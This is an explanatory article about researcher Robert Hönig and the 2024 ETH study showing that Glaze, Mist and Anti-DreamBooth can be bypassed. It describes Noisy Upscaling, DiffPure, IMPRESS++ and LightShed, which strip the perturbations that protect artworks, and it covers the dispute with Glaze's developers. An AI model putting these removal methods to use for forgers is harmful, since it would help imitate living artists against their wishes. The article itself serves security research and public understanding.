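# Robert Hönig: career, publications and work on protecting artists from generative AI

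## Career, collaborators and earlier publications

Robert Hönig is a machine learning researcher who has published from ETH Zurich. His best-known work is about software that artists use to stop AI image generators from copying their style. Before an artist puts a picture online, programs such as Glaze and Mist make small changes to it that are supposed to spoil any attempt to train a model on it. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues found that simple, freely available image-processing methods undo much of this protection. Glaze's developers responded with a new version.

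Public sources do not establish which degrees Hönig holds, what position he had at ETH or where he works now. His earliest confirmed link to ETH dates from March 2023, when he gave an ETH email address on a paper about image search. He also listed ETH as his affiliation on the study of artists' tools, which he and his colleagues released on 17 June 2024 and revised on 11 February 2025. The affiliation does not show what position he held, because master's students, doctoral students and staff all publish under the university's name.

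### The SPY Lab and the co-authors

The 2024 study came out of the Secure and Private AI (SPY) Lab, a research group at ETH. The lab says it usually designs attacks that test how badly machine learning systems can fail, with the aim of making them safer. On 5 February 2025, it announced that its paper on artists' protections had become a spotlight, a status given to a minority of accepted papers, at ICLR 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences.

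Florian Tramèr, the last-named author, leads the lab and has been an assistant professor of computer science at ETH since 2022. He earned his doctorate at Stanford University under the cryptographer Dan Boneh and then spent a year at Google Brain. His CV, as posted online in January 2026, also lists him as co-founder and academic adviser of Invariant Labs, a Zurich company. It lists nine current members of his group but not Hönig, who may have left by then or may have worked with the group without formally joining it.

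Javier Rando was a doctoral student in the lab and has since joined Anthropic. Nicholas Carlini was at Google DeepMind when the study appeared. He and Tramèr had written together for years about attacks on machine learning systems. Their 2022 paper with Evani Radiya-Dixit and Sanghyun Hong, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, dealt with people who alter their photographs to try to stop facial recognition systems from learning to identify them. Hönig and colleagues point out that its conclusion resembles their own, so Hönig's best-known result extends Carlini and Tramèr's earlier argument about faces to artworks.

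### Earlier publications

Hönig's two other papers from ETH have little to do with art or attacks. *DAdaQuant* (Hönig, Zhao and Mullins, 2021) proposed a way to send less data in federated learning, where many devices train one model without handing over their own data. The Hönig on that paper had a University of Cambridge address, and no public source confirms that he is the ETH researcher.

*Bi-Encoder Cascades for Efficient Image Search* (Hönig, Ackermann and Chi, 2023) addresses the computing time needed by search engines that find pictures matching a typed description. These engines use encoders, which are neural networks that turn a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a fitting description. A bi-encoder handles pictures and text separately, so the engine can process its whole picture collection in advance. However, the best encoders require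 a lot of computation, so processing a large collection with them takes a great deal of computing time.

Hönig and his co-authors proposed using two encoders in sequence, which they call a cascade. The first encoder needs less compute than the second and processes every picture once. When a query comes in, the engine ranks the collection with the first encoder's numbers and runs the second encoder on only the top 50 pictures. It then reranks those 50 with the second encoder's numbers, which it stores for later queries. This loses little accuracy, because when the first encoder doesn't rank the right picture first, it usually still ranks it in the top 50.

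The saving depends on how many pictures ever reach anyone's top 50. Let p be the largest fraction that does, S the cost of processing one picture with the small encoder, and L the cost with the large one. An ordinary engine spends L on each picture. The cascade spends at most S + pL on average, so it cuts the cost by a factor of at least

F = L / (S + pL).

Hönig and his co-authors set p to 0.1. In their best result, the small encoder needs 1/15.8 as much computation as the large one, so the formula gives 1 / (0.063 + 0.1), or about 6.1. They tested accuracy on Flickr30k, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The large encoder ranked the right picture first for 75.6% of captions. The small encoder alone scored 6.5 percentage points lower, and the cascade matched the large one.

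The sixfold saving depends on p being 10%, and Hönig and his two colleagues call the evidence for that figure anecdotal. They counted the arithmetic operations each encoder needs but did not measure p on a working search engine. If half of all pictures turned up in someone's top 50, the same pair of encoders would guarantee less than a twofold saving. With p at 10%, the guaranteed saving could not exceed tenfold even if the small encoder needed no computation.

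Searches are slower for early users because the engine starts with no stored results from the largest encoder, so each query triggers up to 50 slow computations. Adding a third, medium-sized encoder that passes only 14 of the 50 pictures to the largest one cut this early delay by a factor of between 1.75 and 1.97, but reduced the overall saving from 6.1 to 5.2 in the case above.

Hönig's other ETH paper is more theoretical, and he is the fifth of its six authors. Donhauser, Lokna and colleagues (2024), in *Certified private data release for sparse Lipschitz functions*, asked how a hospital, say, could publish useful data without exposing any patient. Their approach is to release an artificial data set in place of the real one, under a guarantee called differential privacy. In its basic form the guarantee concerns any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. For every set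 of possible outputs O, the algorithm A has to satisfy

P[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ O].

When ε is small, the published data look nearly the same whether or not a given person took part, so a reader can infer very little about that person.

Privacy of this kind reduces accuracy. The loss is the largest disagreement between the real and the artificial data over a class of questions that an analyst might ask. Here the class consists of Lipschitz functions, whose values cannot jump when the input changes only slightly. For data with d columns and n records, the worst error over all such functions shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d), so with ten columns, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many records. Donhauser and his co-authors therefore considered only functions that depend on a small number s of the columns. This replaces d with s in the exponent, and with s = 2, halving the error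 takes about four times as many records.

Their algorithm also computes a certificate, which is an upper limit on the error for the particular data set being released. One step still lacks an efficient practical version, and Donhauser and colleagues leave this to future work, along with the question of how the error should depend on d. They first circulated the paper in 2023 as *Sample-efficient private data release for Lipschitz functions under sparsity assumptions*, so a bibliographic index may count the two titles as separate works.

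### Concepts behind the 2024 study

The study of artists' tools belongs to adversarial machine learning, the field that examines how learning systems behave when someone is trying to make them fail. The system under attack here is a diffusion model, a type of image generator. During training, the developer adds random noise to a picture and has a neural network predict that noise. The training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce the error in its prediction. After many millions of such rounds, the network can start from pure noise and repeatedly subtract a little of the noise it predicts until an image appears. Because the training pictures come with captions, a user can steer the process with a written prompt.

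Stable Diffusion, the openly available model that Hönig and his co-authors used, works on a compressed version of the picture. Its encoder turns the image into a much smaller block of numbers called a latent representation. Its denoiser removes noise from that block, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. A tool for protecting art can therefore target the encoder or the denoiser.

Training a diffusion model from scratch takes an enormous number of images, but fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, takes only a few. The existing model can already generate images of shoes, horses and astronauts, and a short round of training on one artist's pictures is enough to change how it depicts these subjects. Anyone with the pictures and a suitable graphics card can do this at home with free scripts.

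Style mimicry means using a generative model to make new images in a particular artist's style, for example a spaceship as Van Gogh might have painted it. Van Gogh's name in the prompt may be enough, because the original training data contain so many reproductions of his work. Successfully mimicking a living illustrator with a modest online portfolio depends mostly on fine-tuning. Many such artists fear that imitators will take their customers. Style has no agreed mathematical definition, so Hönig and colleagues count mimicry as successful if a human observer would say that the new image has the artist's style.

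An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine learning model go wrong. Researchers first studied such changes as a weakness of image classifiers: a program can alter the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, and the classifier's answer changes completely. The computation is training turned around. In training, the picture stays fixed and an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its error. To find a perturbation, the algorithm keeps the model fixed and adjusts the picture x by a change δ that makes the error as large as possible, within a limit on the size of δ that keeps the change hard to see:

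maximise error(x + δ), subject to size(δ) ≤ limit.

Protection tools use this technique defensively. The artist runs the software on a picture before publishing it, in order to disrupt any model that a forger later trains on the published copy. Glaze and Mist target the encoder. They choose δ so that the latent representation of, say, a watercolour decodes to a picture in some other style, and a model fine-tuned on the protected image should then learn the wrong style. Anti-DreamBooth targets the denoiser and chooses δ to make its noise predictions as inaccurate as possible. Its developers meant it to stop people from making fake personalised images, but Hönig and his co-authors found that it also works against style mimicry when the forger doesn't try to get round it.

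All of these tools compute the perturbation in advance, using models available to their developers. The forger may use a different model, different training settings or an altered copy of the picture. The perturbation then has to work under conditions that differ from those used to compute it.

Security researchers insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they are meant to defeat, because a defence can look strong against every existing method and still fail as soon as somebody studies how it works. Tramèr and Carlini wrote a paper on adaptive attacks with Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry several years before the study of artists' tools.

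A forger has an advantage over an artist because the artist must choose a protection before publishing a picture. Later updates to the protection tool cannot change copies that have already been downloaded, so the forger can save a copy and keep trying different methods on it, including ones developed after publication.

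## The 2024 test of tools that protect artists' styles

In the 2024 study, Hönig and his co-authors acted as forgers trying to imitate an artist's style using only protected copies of the artist's pictures. They tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, and paid people to compare the forgeries with ones made from the same artist's unprotected work.

### How the three tools work

Glaze and Mist both target the encoder. As Shan, Cryan and colleagues explain in *Glaze* (2023), their program first picks a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own. It then uses an existing model to repaint the artwork in that style while keeping the same subject. Finally, it searches for a perturbation δ that makes the encoder treat the original picture x like the repainted one, x′:

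minimise distance(E(x + δ), E(x′)), subject to visible change(δ) < p.

Here E is the encoder and p limits how different the picture may look to a person. Because x and x′ show the same scene, their latent representations differ mainly in style. Glaze can therefore use the small change that p allows to target style rather than the shapes and positions of objects. At the limit that Shan and colleagues chose, more than 92% of 1,156 surveyed artists said they would post the altered picture in place of the original.

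Mist pulls every picture towards the same target, a high-contrast image of the word "MIST" repeated many times. Liang and Wu's *Mist* (2023) describes a mode that attacks the encoder, a mode that attacks the denoiser, and a default mode that combines both. Hönig and colleagues tested only the encoder mode, so their results do not directly measure how well the default mode protects pictures. Liang and Wu's tests suggest that the encoder mode was a reasonable choice. It protected better than the denoiser mode against DreamBooth, a popular fine-tuning method. The default mode protected untouched pictures better than the encoder mode did, but was somewhat worse after cropping and resizing.

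*Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) targets the denoiser instead. Because the denoiser changes as the forger trains it on the protected pictures, the tool simulates that training. In its more elaborate version, it fine-tunes a copy of the model, computes a perturbation that raises the copy's error, trains the copy further on the perturbed pictures and repeats the cycle.

### What the forger has and controls

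A threat model sets out what an attacker has and can do. In this test's threat model, the artist has protected every available picture, so the forger has no untouched originals. The forger controls everything after the download, including any processing of the pictures, the choice of base model and the fine-tuning.

The assumption about the pictures favours the artist, because most working artists have years of unprotected work online that a forger can train on. Assuming that the forger controls the fine-tuning is realistic, because the training happens on the forger's own computer. Shan and colleagues had also assumed a forger who knows about Glaze and tries to defeat it.

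### Four countermeasures

Gaussian noising is the simplest of the four methods that Hönig and his co-authors tried. The forger adds random noise to the protected pictures, which disturbs the carefully computed perturbation. But a model trained on noisy pictures learns to produce noisy pictures. Shan and colleagues had already tested this method against Glaze and found that the forgeries lost quality at least as fast as the protection lost strength. When they cleaned up the forgeries with denoising software, artists still rated the protection successful more than 85% of the time. However, they cleaned the model's output after the model had already learned from damaged pictures.

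The other three countermeasures clean the pictures before fine-tuning. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure to protect image classifiers from adversarial perturbations. DiffPure adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and fill in what a normal picture would contain. It also works against artists' protection tools because they rely on the same kind of perturbation.

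Noisy Upscaling follows the same principle with an upscaler, a model that turns a small picture into a larger, more detailed one. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), many tools concentrate their perturbations in fine detail. An upscaler that has learned to handle noisy input redraws this detail and removes much of the perturbation along with the noise. Some of the artist's own detail may be lost too, since the upscaler can only estimate what was there, but Hönig and his co-authors found that upscaling by itself does not degrade art.

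IMPRESS++ is their stronger version of an earlier method. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, had noticed that when Stable Diffusion encodes and decodes an ordinary picture, the result looks almost the same as the original. When it does this to a Glaze-protected Monet, the result drifts towards another style, such as Cubism. IMPRESS therefore looks for a picture z that survives the round trip and still resembles the protected picture:

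minimise ‖z − D(E(z))‖² + α × max(visible difference − limit, 0).

The first term measures how much z changes when the encoder E and the decoder D process it. The second penalises z for differing too much from the protected picture, and α sets the weight of that penalty.

Glaze's developers, Shan, Wu and colleagues, criticized IMPRESS in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) after rerunning it with its inventors' code. The original tests had concentrated on famous painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the base model could already imitate. On work by the contemporary artists Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the method produced forgeries with obvious flaws. It also did badly on smoothly painted surfaces and blurred unprotected pictures.

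Shan, Wu and their co-authors also objected to the automatic score that Cao and colleagues had used, which is based on whether software assigns a forgery to the right genre. A very bad Cubist painting is still Cubist, so a ruined picture can still score well. Glaze's developers had used a similar score in their 2023 paper and dropped it that October.

### The user study

Hönig and his co-authors avoided two of these weaknesses by including living artists and having people judge the pictures. They used 18 images by each of five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 separately on the original art, as a baseline, and on protected art. Both models then generated pictures from the same 10 prompts.

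Five annotators compared each pair of pictures. They judged quality and style separately, because a protection tool can work either by lowering the forgery's quality or by changing its style. The study covered 15 scenarios, with each of the three tools tested against the four countermeasures and without any countermeasure.

For each artist and scenario, the success rate is

success rate = judgments preferring the forgery from protected art / (10 prompts × 5 annotators).

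If annotators prefer that forgery in 21 of 50 judgments, the success rate is 42%. A rate of 50% means they cannot tell the two kinds of forgery apart, and a rate near zero means the tool works. Each scenario has 500 judgments of quality and 500 of style across all ten artists.

### Glaze without any countermeasure

Glaze performed much worse than its developers' evaluation implied, even when the forger did not alter the protected pictures. Annotators preferred the forgery from Glaze-protected art in 30.8% of style judgments and 22.2% of quality judgments. Hönig and colleagues give this result as 30% and compare it with an upper limit of 10% that they derived from the original Glaze paper.

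The derivation is needed because the two studies asked different questions. Shan, Cryan and their colleagues had not asked artists to choose between two forgeries. They showed them forgeries beside real works and asked how successful the protection was. An annotator who compares two forgeries should prefer the one from protected art only if that forgery succeeds or the baseline fails. This gives

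P(prefers forgery from protected art) ≤ P(baseline fails) + P(forgery from protected art succeeds).

In the Glaze paper, forgeries made from unprotected art failed in about 4% of ratings and forgeries made from protected art succeeded in about 6%, for a total of 10%. The unrounded figures give a limit of 10.3% for contemporary artists and 10.9% for historical ones, so rounding cannot explain a result of 22% or 31%.

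Part of the explanation is the fine-tuning script, the program that trains the model on the artist's pictures. Hönig and his co-authors found that Glaze protected much less well when they replaced its developers' script with another. A perturbation works by changing what the model learns from a picture, and the script determines how long the model trains and how strongly each picture changes it. A test with a single script therefore measures only how well the tool resists that script, and a forger can use another. The developers' script also used an older base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which may account for some of the difference.

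The comparison with 10% has its own weakness because it sets artists' ratings against other people's choices. Annotators who guess will pick the forgery half the time, so careless judgments alone could push the success rate above the limit.

### Results with countermeasures

Noisy Upscaling was the most effective single countermeasure. Its median success rate across artists was above 40% against each of the three tools. It averaged 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. Glaze's developers had objected that IMPRESS worked mainly for painters whose styles the model had already learned. Because these two rates are similar, that objection doesn't apply to Noisy Upscaling.

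These rates are below 50%, so on average the tools had some effect. With 50 independent judgments for a single artist, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the gap between 42% and 50% could easily be chance. With 500 judgments, the margin is about 4 points and the gap is probably real. Annotators had to choose one picture from each pair and may have found both convincing, so a rate of 42% does not mean that the other 58% of forgeries failed. An artist who wants to stop imitators gains little if a forgery from protected art is only slightly worse than one from unprotected art.

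In their summary, Hönig and colleagues write that these techniques "significantly degrade existing protections" and that all the protections "can be easily bypassed". The averages firmly support the first, weaker claim. The second is fair if bypassing a tool means producing a usable forgery, but overstated if it means removing every effect of the perturbation.

The study also reports a "best-of-4" measure, which keeps the most successful of the four countermeasures' results for each picture. This is a plausible attack, since a forger can run all four methods and keep the best picture. But the measure favors the countermeasures, because they get four attempts and the baseline gets only one. If all five pictures were equally good on average and differed only by chance, one of the four countermeasure pictures would be the best 80% of the time, so a score of about 80% would indicate parity. The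 results for Noisy Upscaling alone are better evidence, because they compare one attempt with one.

A more serious concern is that Hönig and his co-authors used crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, as judges because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to take part. Shan and colleagues had warned in their reply to IMPRESS that such workers often lack the expertise to judge mimicry. If the workers missed differences that an illustrator would see, their choices would be closer to a 50% split, and the countermeasures would look more successful than they were.

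The study included controls on the annotators' work. The annotators also rejected the forgery from untreated Glaze-protected art in almost 78% of quality judgments, which shows that they were not simply guessing. They may still have missed subtler faults in style. Art directors might notice faults that most casual buyers would miss, so the importance of these faults depends on whom a forger needs to fool.

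### Differences between artists

Results for individual artists varied widely around the averages. For one artist, labelled A1 in the study, the success rate was as low as 12%, equivalent to 6 out of 50 judgments. Protection still helped A1, so the study does not show that these tools fail for everyone.

Later work suggests that such differences are not due to chance alone. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six other protection methods to 300 artworks, fine-tuned a model on each protected work, and scored the forgeries with software. On average, protection varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated fine-tuning runs with different random starting points. Works that were hard to protect with one method also tended to be hard to protect with the others.

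Kang and her co-authors also tried Noisy Upscaling against the strongest perturbations in their test. By one measure of style, the best single method still protected 54% of the artworks well enough to pass a threshold, which they set where human raters judged about half the forgeries to be failures. So Noisy Upscaling removed most of the protection overall, but far more from some pictures than from others.

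Texture explains some of this. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* reports that a perturbation is easier to separate from the picture in flat, evenly coloured art than in rough or heavily textured art. Glaze's developers saw the same pattern when they tried Noisy Upscaling. An illustrator who works in flat colour may therefore get less protection from these tools than a painter with visible brushwork.

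### Tests of newer versions

The user study tested Glaze 1.1, and both Glaze and Mist have since had major updates. Hönig and his co-authors tried their countermeasures on Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2 and concluded that mimicry still worked. But they used only one artist's work and judged the pictures by eye, without a user study. This shows that the newer versions can fail, but because artists differed so much in the main experiment, it is little evidence of how often.

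Tests by Glaze's developers give some support to the results for Glaze 2.0. In those tests, Noisy Upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and the developers responded with version 2.1.

Mist v2 changed its method more substantially. According to *Pixel is a Barrier* (2024), it uses an improved targeted attack that is especially effective when the perturbation has to be very small. This attack steers the denoiser's predictions towards a chosen target, whereas the version in the user study attacked the encoder. Mist's developers, the Psyker Team, advertised "resilience against denoising methods", which include Noisy Upscaling. Elsewhere they were more cautious, calling Mist v2 imperfect but "certainly better than nothing".

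## The argument against perturbation tools, Glaze's reply and later evidence

New versions of Glaze and Mist can fix weaknesses that researchers found in the old ones. Hönig and colleagues argue that updates will never be enough, because the artist has to act before the forger does. A forger can keep a downloaded picture and wait for a better method, so a protection has to withstand every method that forgers will have for as long as anyone wants to copy the style.

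### Origins in facial recognition

Carlini and Tramèr had already made this argument with Radiya-Dixit and Hong in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, first released in 2021. The paper examined Fawkes and LowKey, two programs that alter photographs so that a system trained on them fails to recognise the same person in unaltered ones. Glaze grew out of Fawkes. In *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy with Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng* (2024), an episode of the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, Zheng recalled that artists had written to the Fawkes team to ask for something similar for art.

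Earlier tests of such programs had a single round, in which users altered their photographs, a company trained a model on them, and the researchers measured how often the model failed. Radiya-Dixit and her co-authors described a game with many rounds, where the company keeps everything it has collected. If the company finds a training method that defeats every alteration in use up to last year, it can train on last year's photographs and ignore all newer ones, so users' later improvements do not help them. Radiya-Dixit and her co-authors therefore deny that there will be an "arms race".

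Their experiments used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 people in turn, they altered all of the person's training photographs and tested the system on unaltered ones. Waiting was enough to defeat both programs. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and failed against MagFace, a recognition model published in March 2021. LowKey failed against a system built on CLIP, an OpenAI model released in the same month as LowKey.

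A company that did not want to wait could run the public program on other people's photographs, without needing its source code. It could then use the pairs of altered and unaltered photographs to train a model to recognize both pictures in a pair as the same person. Access to the program also let the company detect altered photographs with near-perfect accuracy.

The argument also applies to art, with some differences. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues rely on the fact that faces change slowly, so a model trained on someone's pictures at 20 can still recognise them at 30. An artist's style may change more, and old downloads would then only help a forger imitate the older style. But a forger can see at once whether an imitation looks right and try another method if it doesn't, while the artist usually doesn't learn whether the protection worked.

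If the argument is right, artists cannot count on a perturbation to last. The argument leaves open how long one will last, which matters to working artists because a forger who wants to undercut an illustrator this month gains nothing from a method that defeats the protection in three years. The results of the 2024 study are more damaging to Glaze than the general argument, because Hönig and his co-authors succeeded with "low-effort and 'off-the-shelf' techniques" that forgers could already use.

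### Disclosure and publication

Hönig and his co-authors told Glaze's developers about the attack before releasing the study on 17 June 2024. In their public reply, the Glaze team thanked them for this and announced that a more resistant version, Glaze 2.1, would be available later that day.

After the reply, the SPY Lab published a blog post on 27 June called "Glazing over security", which argued that the Glaze team's actions might not be in its users' best interest. Carlini also wrote an essay, "Why I Attack", about his motives for security research. The show notes to Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* date the essay to June 2024.

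The study received two spotlights. One was at a workshop on generative AI and law at ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, rather than in the conference's main programme. The SPY Lab announced the other for ICLR 2025, where the study appeared as a full conference paper.

In the abstract of the first version and the workshop version, Hönig and colleagues end by urging the development of "alternative non-technological solutions". In the ICLR version, they changed this to "alternative protective solutions" and left the rest of the abstract the same, including the warning about a "false sense of security".

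The new wording fits the argument better. A weakness in perturbations gives artists a reason to look for other kinds of protection, but it does not show that every technical protection will fail. The original wording was closer to that of the 2021 paper on faces, which called legislation the "only hope" for users. The authors have not publicly explained the change.

This recommendation, which Hönig made with three co-authors, is the closest he has come to a public position on AI policy. No known talk, interview or essay of his own deals with AI safety or governance.

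### The reply from Glaze's developers

Glaze's developers confirmed part of the result in their own tests but objected that Noisy Upscaling also removes the artist's work. They compared the method to firing many small pellets at a picture and filling in the holes. The details the upscaler generates replace the perturbation, but also details of the style that the forger wants to copy. The developers found the damage worst in faces, textured art and high-contrast art.

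The Glaze team is right that the cleaned pictures lose detail, but the user study had people judge the finished forgeries. The lost detail should have made those forgeries look worse than the ones made from unprotected art, yet annotators preferred them in more than 40% of comparisons. The team's first tests also used its own imitation of the attack. After Hönig and his co-authors sent their code, the team added new results and acknowledged that this code produced better pictures.

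The team also pointed out that the attack's effect varies between artists. It tends to work best on flat, smooth art and on styles that the base model already knows well, such as anime. In its general description of the tool, Glaze's team says that the changes are most visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, although version 2.0 reduced the problem. Artists who work in flat colour therefore get the most visible changes and possibly the least protection.

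The Glaze team says the "key difference of opinion" is about the value of imperfect tools. Anti-virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters all fail sometimes, but people are still better off with them. The team adds that imitators harm artists every day, so a tool can do a lot of good before somebody breaks it. It thinks most artists understand that they will have to update the software and reprocess their pictures.

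Hönig and his co-authors warn that an unreliable tool can mislead artists into believing that it is safe to publish their work. The 2021 paper spells out the reasoning for photographs. Some people who would otherwise have kept their pictures offline may post them because they trust the tool, and they end up with less privacy than before. Someone who would have posted the pictures anyway loses little by using it. The team overstates the warning by Hönig and his co-authors when it attributes to them the view that nobody should release a tool that might fail later, and that imperfect protection is worse than none.

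Whether Glaze does harm in this way depends on how many artists publish because of it, which neither side has measured. Zheng gave some anecdotal evidence in the podcast when she said the tools give artists hope and "allow them to continue to post their artwork online". She meant this as a benefit, and it is one if the protection holds, but these are the artists Hönig and his colleagues worry about if it fails.

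The Glaze team gives artists fair warning that the tool is "not a permanent solution", citing the 2021 paper on faces as the reason and describing both IMPRESS and Noisy Upscaling as known attacks. However, the same description assures readers that adding noise, resizing or filtering a picture will not break Glaze. This may be true of each step alone, but Noisy Upscaling combines noise with a form of resizing, and a reader without technical training could easily become overconfident.

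The comparison with spam filters is also imperfect. Updating Glaze protects new pictures, just as updating a filter catches new messages, but a forger can keep using old pictures he saved, while an old spam message that slipped through does little further harm. When the host of Big Brains suggested that artists cannot protect a picture again once it is online, Ben Zhao disagreed. He said AI companies constantly look for new data, so if an artist deletes an old web page and puts up protected versions, the pictures "will look fresh" and the companies will collect them.

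Zhao's answer works against a company that has never collected the originals or has thrown them away, and against a forger who starts looking for pictures after the replacement. It does nothing about copies that somebody has already saved, and a forger needs few of them. Hönig and his co-authors used only 18 pictures per artist.

### Glaze 2.1 and later versions

The Glaze team described version 2.1 as "short term tweaks" to version 2.0 and said it was planning a stronger update. To show the effect of the tweaks, the team published a few examples of Noisy Upscaling applied to pictures protected with 2.1, including detailed photographs, heavily textured art and art with smoother colours. Because the team chose the pictures, the examples can show that the protection sometimes survives, but not how often.

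Within about three months, other researchers had trained a generative model to remove the perturbations added by the new version, Glaze 2.1. *GLEAN* (2024) reports "promising results" from this model. That is weaker evidence than a user study of finished forgeries, but the speed fits the prediction that attackers can adapt to each update.

Glaze's developers had tried to make such adaptation harder. They give the program away but keep its source code secret to "raise the bar for adaptive attacks". They also say the perturbation differs for each picture. The experiments on faces suggest that secrecy helps only a little, because anyone who can run the program can produce as many pairs of protected and unprotected pictures as they need. Radiya-Dixit and her co-authors suggested that a secret random element for each user might block this kind of training, but called it an open problem. Such an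 element would still not stop a forger who waits for better models.

Later results are mixed. In a 2026 test by Kang, Park and colleagues, some artworks kept some protection after Noisy Upscaling. This suggests that a tool can still make imitation harder after a known attack, but it doesn't show whether the tool would withstand future ones.

In November 2026, the current version for Windows was Glaze 2.2. The tool's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, highlights support for newer Nvidia graphics cards but lists no security change since the one in version 2.1.

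### Nightshade and LightShed

Zhao and Zheng's group also makes Nightshade, which targets companies that train large models on pictures from the web. Glaze is designed to hide a style, whereas Nightshade is designed to teach the model something false about a subject. In Zhao's example, a person sees a cow in a green field, but the model learns from the picture as if it showed an old car. He said that 100 or 200 such pictures could be enough to make a model draw cars when asked for cows. The damage can spread to related subjects, so pictures that corrupt "dog" may also affect "puppy" and "wolf".

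In 2025, Hanna Foerster and colleagues from Cambridge, TU Darmstadt and the University of Texas at San Antonio presented LightShed, a program that detects and removes the perturbations of both tools. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version. LightShed's autoencoder learns from examples of protected pictures to ignore the subject of a picture x and to output only an estimate δ̂ of the perturbation. The program then calculates the entropy of this estimate, which measures how varied its values are:

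H(δ̂) = −Σ p(v) × log₂ p(v).

Here p(v) is the share of the estimate that has the value v. A blank estimate has zero entropy, so an entropy above a chosen threshold suggests that the picture is protected. LightShed then subtracts the estimate to get a cleaned picture, x − δ̂.

In Foerster and her co-authors' tests, LightShed detected Nightshade-protected pictures with 99.98% accuracy. This figure covers only the detection of Nightshade, not how well a forger could imitate an artist from cleaned Glaze pictures. The team also reported successfully removing the protection. According to the University of Cambridge (2025), the researchers publicised the work to tell artists about major problems with the tools. In TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness*, they call it a wake-up call and an opportunity to develop better protection together. They share the code only on request and for research.

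Nightshade's developers had expected detection and argued that it would not defeat their purpose. *Nightshade* (2023) notes that a company would have to check millions or billions of pictures. If the company managed to detect the protected ones and left them out, Nightshade would serve as a "do-not-train" filter, which is what many artists want.

LightShed weakens this reply because the company can clean the pictures and use them anyway. Checking a billion pictures would still take computing time, but errors would not be a serious obstacle. If LightShed were wrong about 0.02% of unprotected pictures, it would mistakenly flag about 200,000 in a billion, which a company could easily do without. Zheng hopes Nightshade will make unlicensed pictures so expensive to use that paying artists becomes cheaper, but a cheap and reliable way to remove the protection would undermine that.

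Detecting protected pictures is much less useful to a forger who wants to imitate one particular artist. Excluding those pictures would leave the forger with nothing to train on, so the forger needs to be able to remove the protection.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) helps explain why a program can learn to recognise perturbations that differ from picture to picture. It reports that Glaze and Nightshade adapt their changes closely to each picture's content, but that the changes still have a regular structure. Applying one tool after the other made this structure easier to detect, so an artist who uses both for extra safety may make the protection easier for a program like LightShed to find. The paper suggests that future tools try less regular perturbations. These might be harder to detect, but they would still be fixed once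 the picture is published.

### Protection that can change after publication

The first-mover argument does not apply to laws or to the rules of an image service, because both can change after an artist has published a picture. In March 2025, after users made large numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli with ChatGPT's new image mode, OpenAI announced safeguards to block some requests for the styles of living artists. The company can update these safeguards whenever users find a way round them. However, they have no effect on a forger who runs an openly available model at home, the case Hönig and his co-authors tested.

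Glaze's developers also see their tool as a stopgap until the law protects artists better. Zheng said she hopes that in two or three years nobody will need Glaze or Nightshade. Zhao testified before the Illinois legislature in November 2023 and has cited Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, as a sign of progress. Illustrators have a harder case, because copyright covers particular works but not an artist's style.
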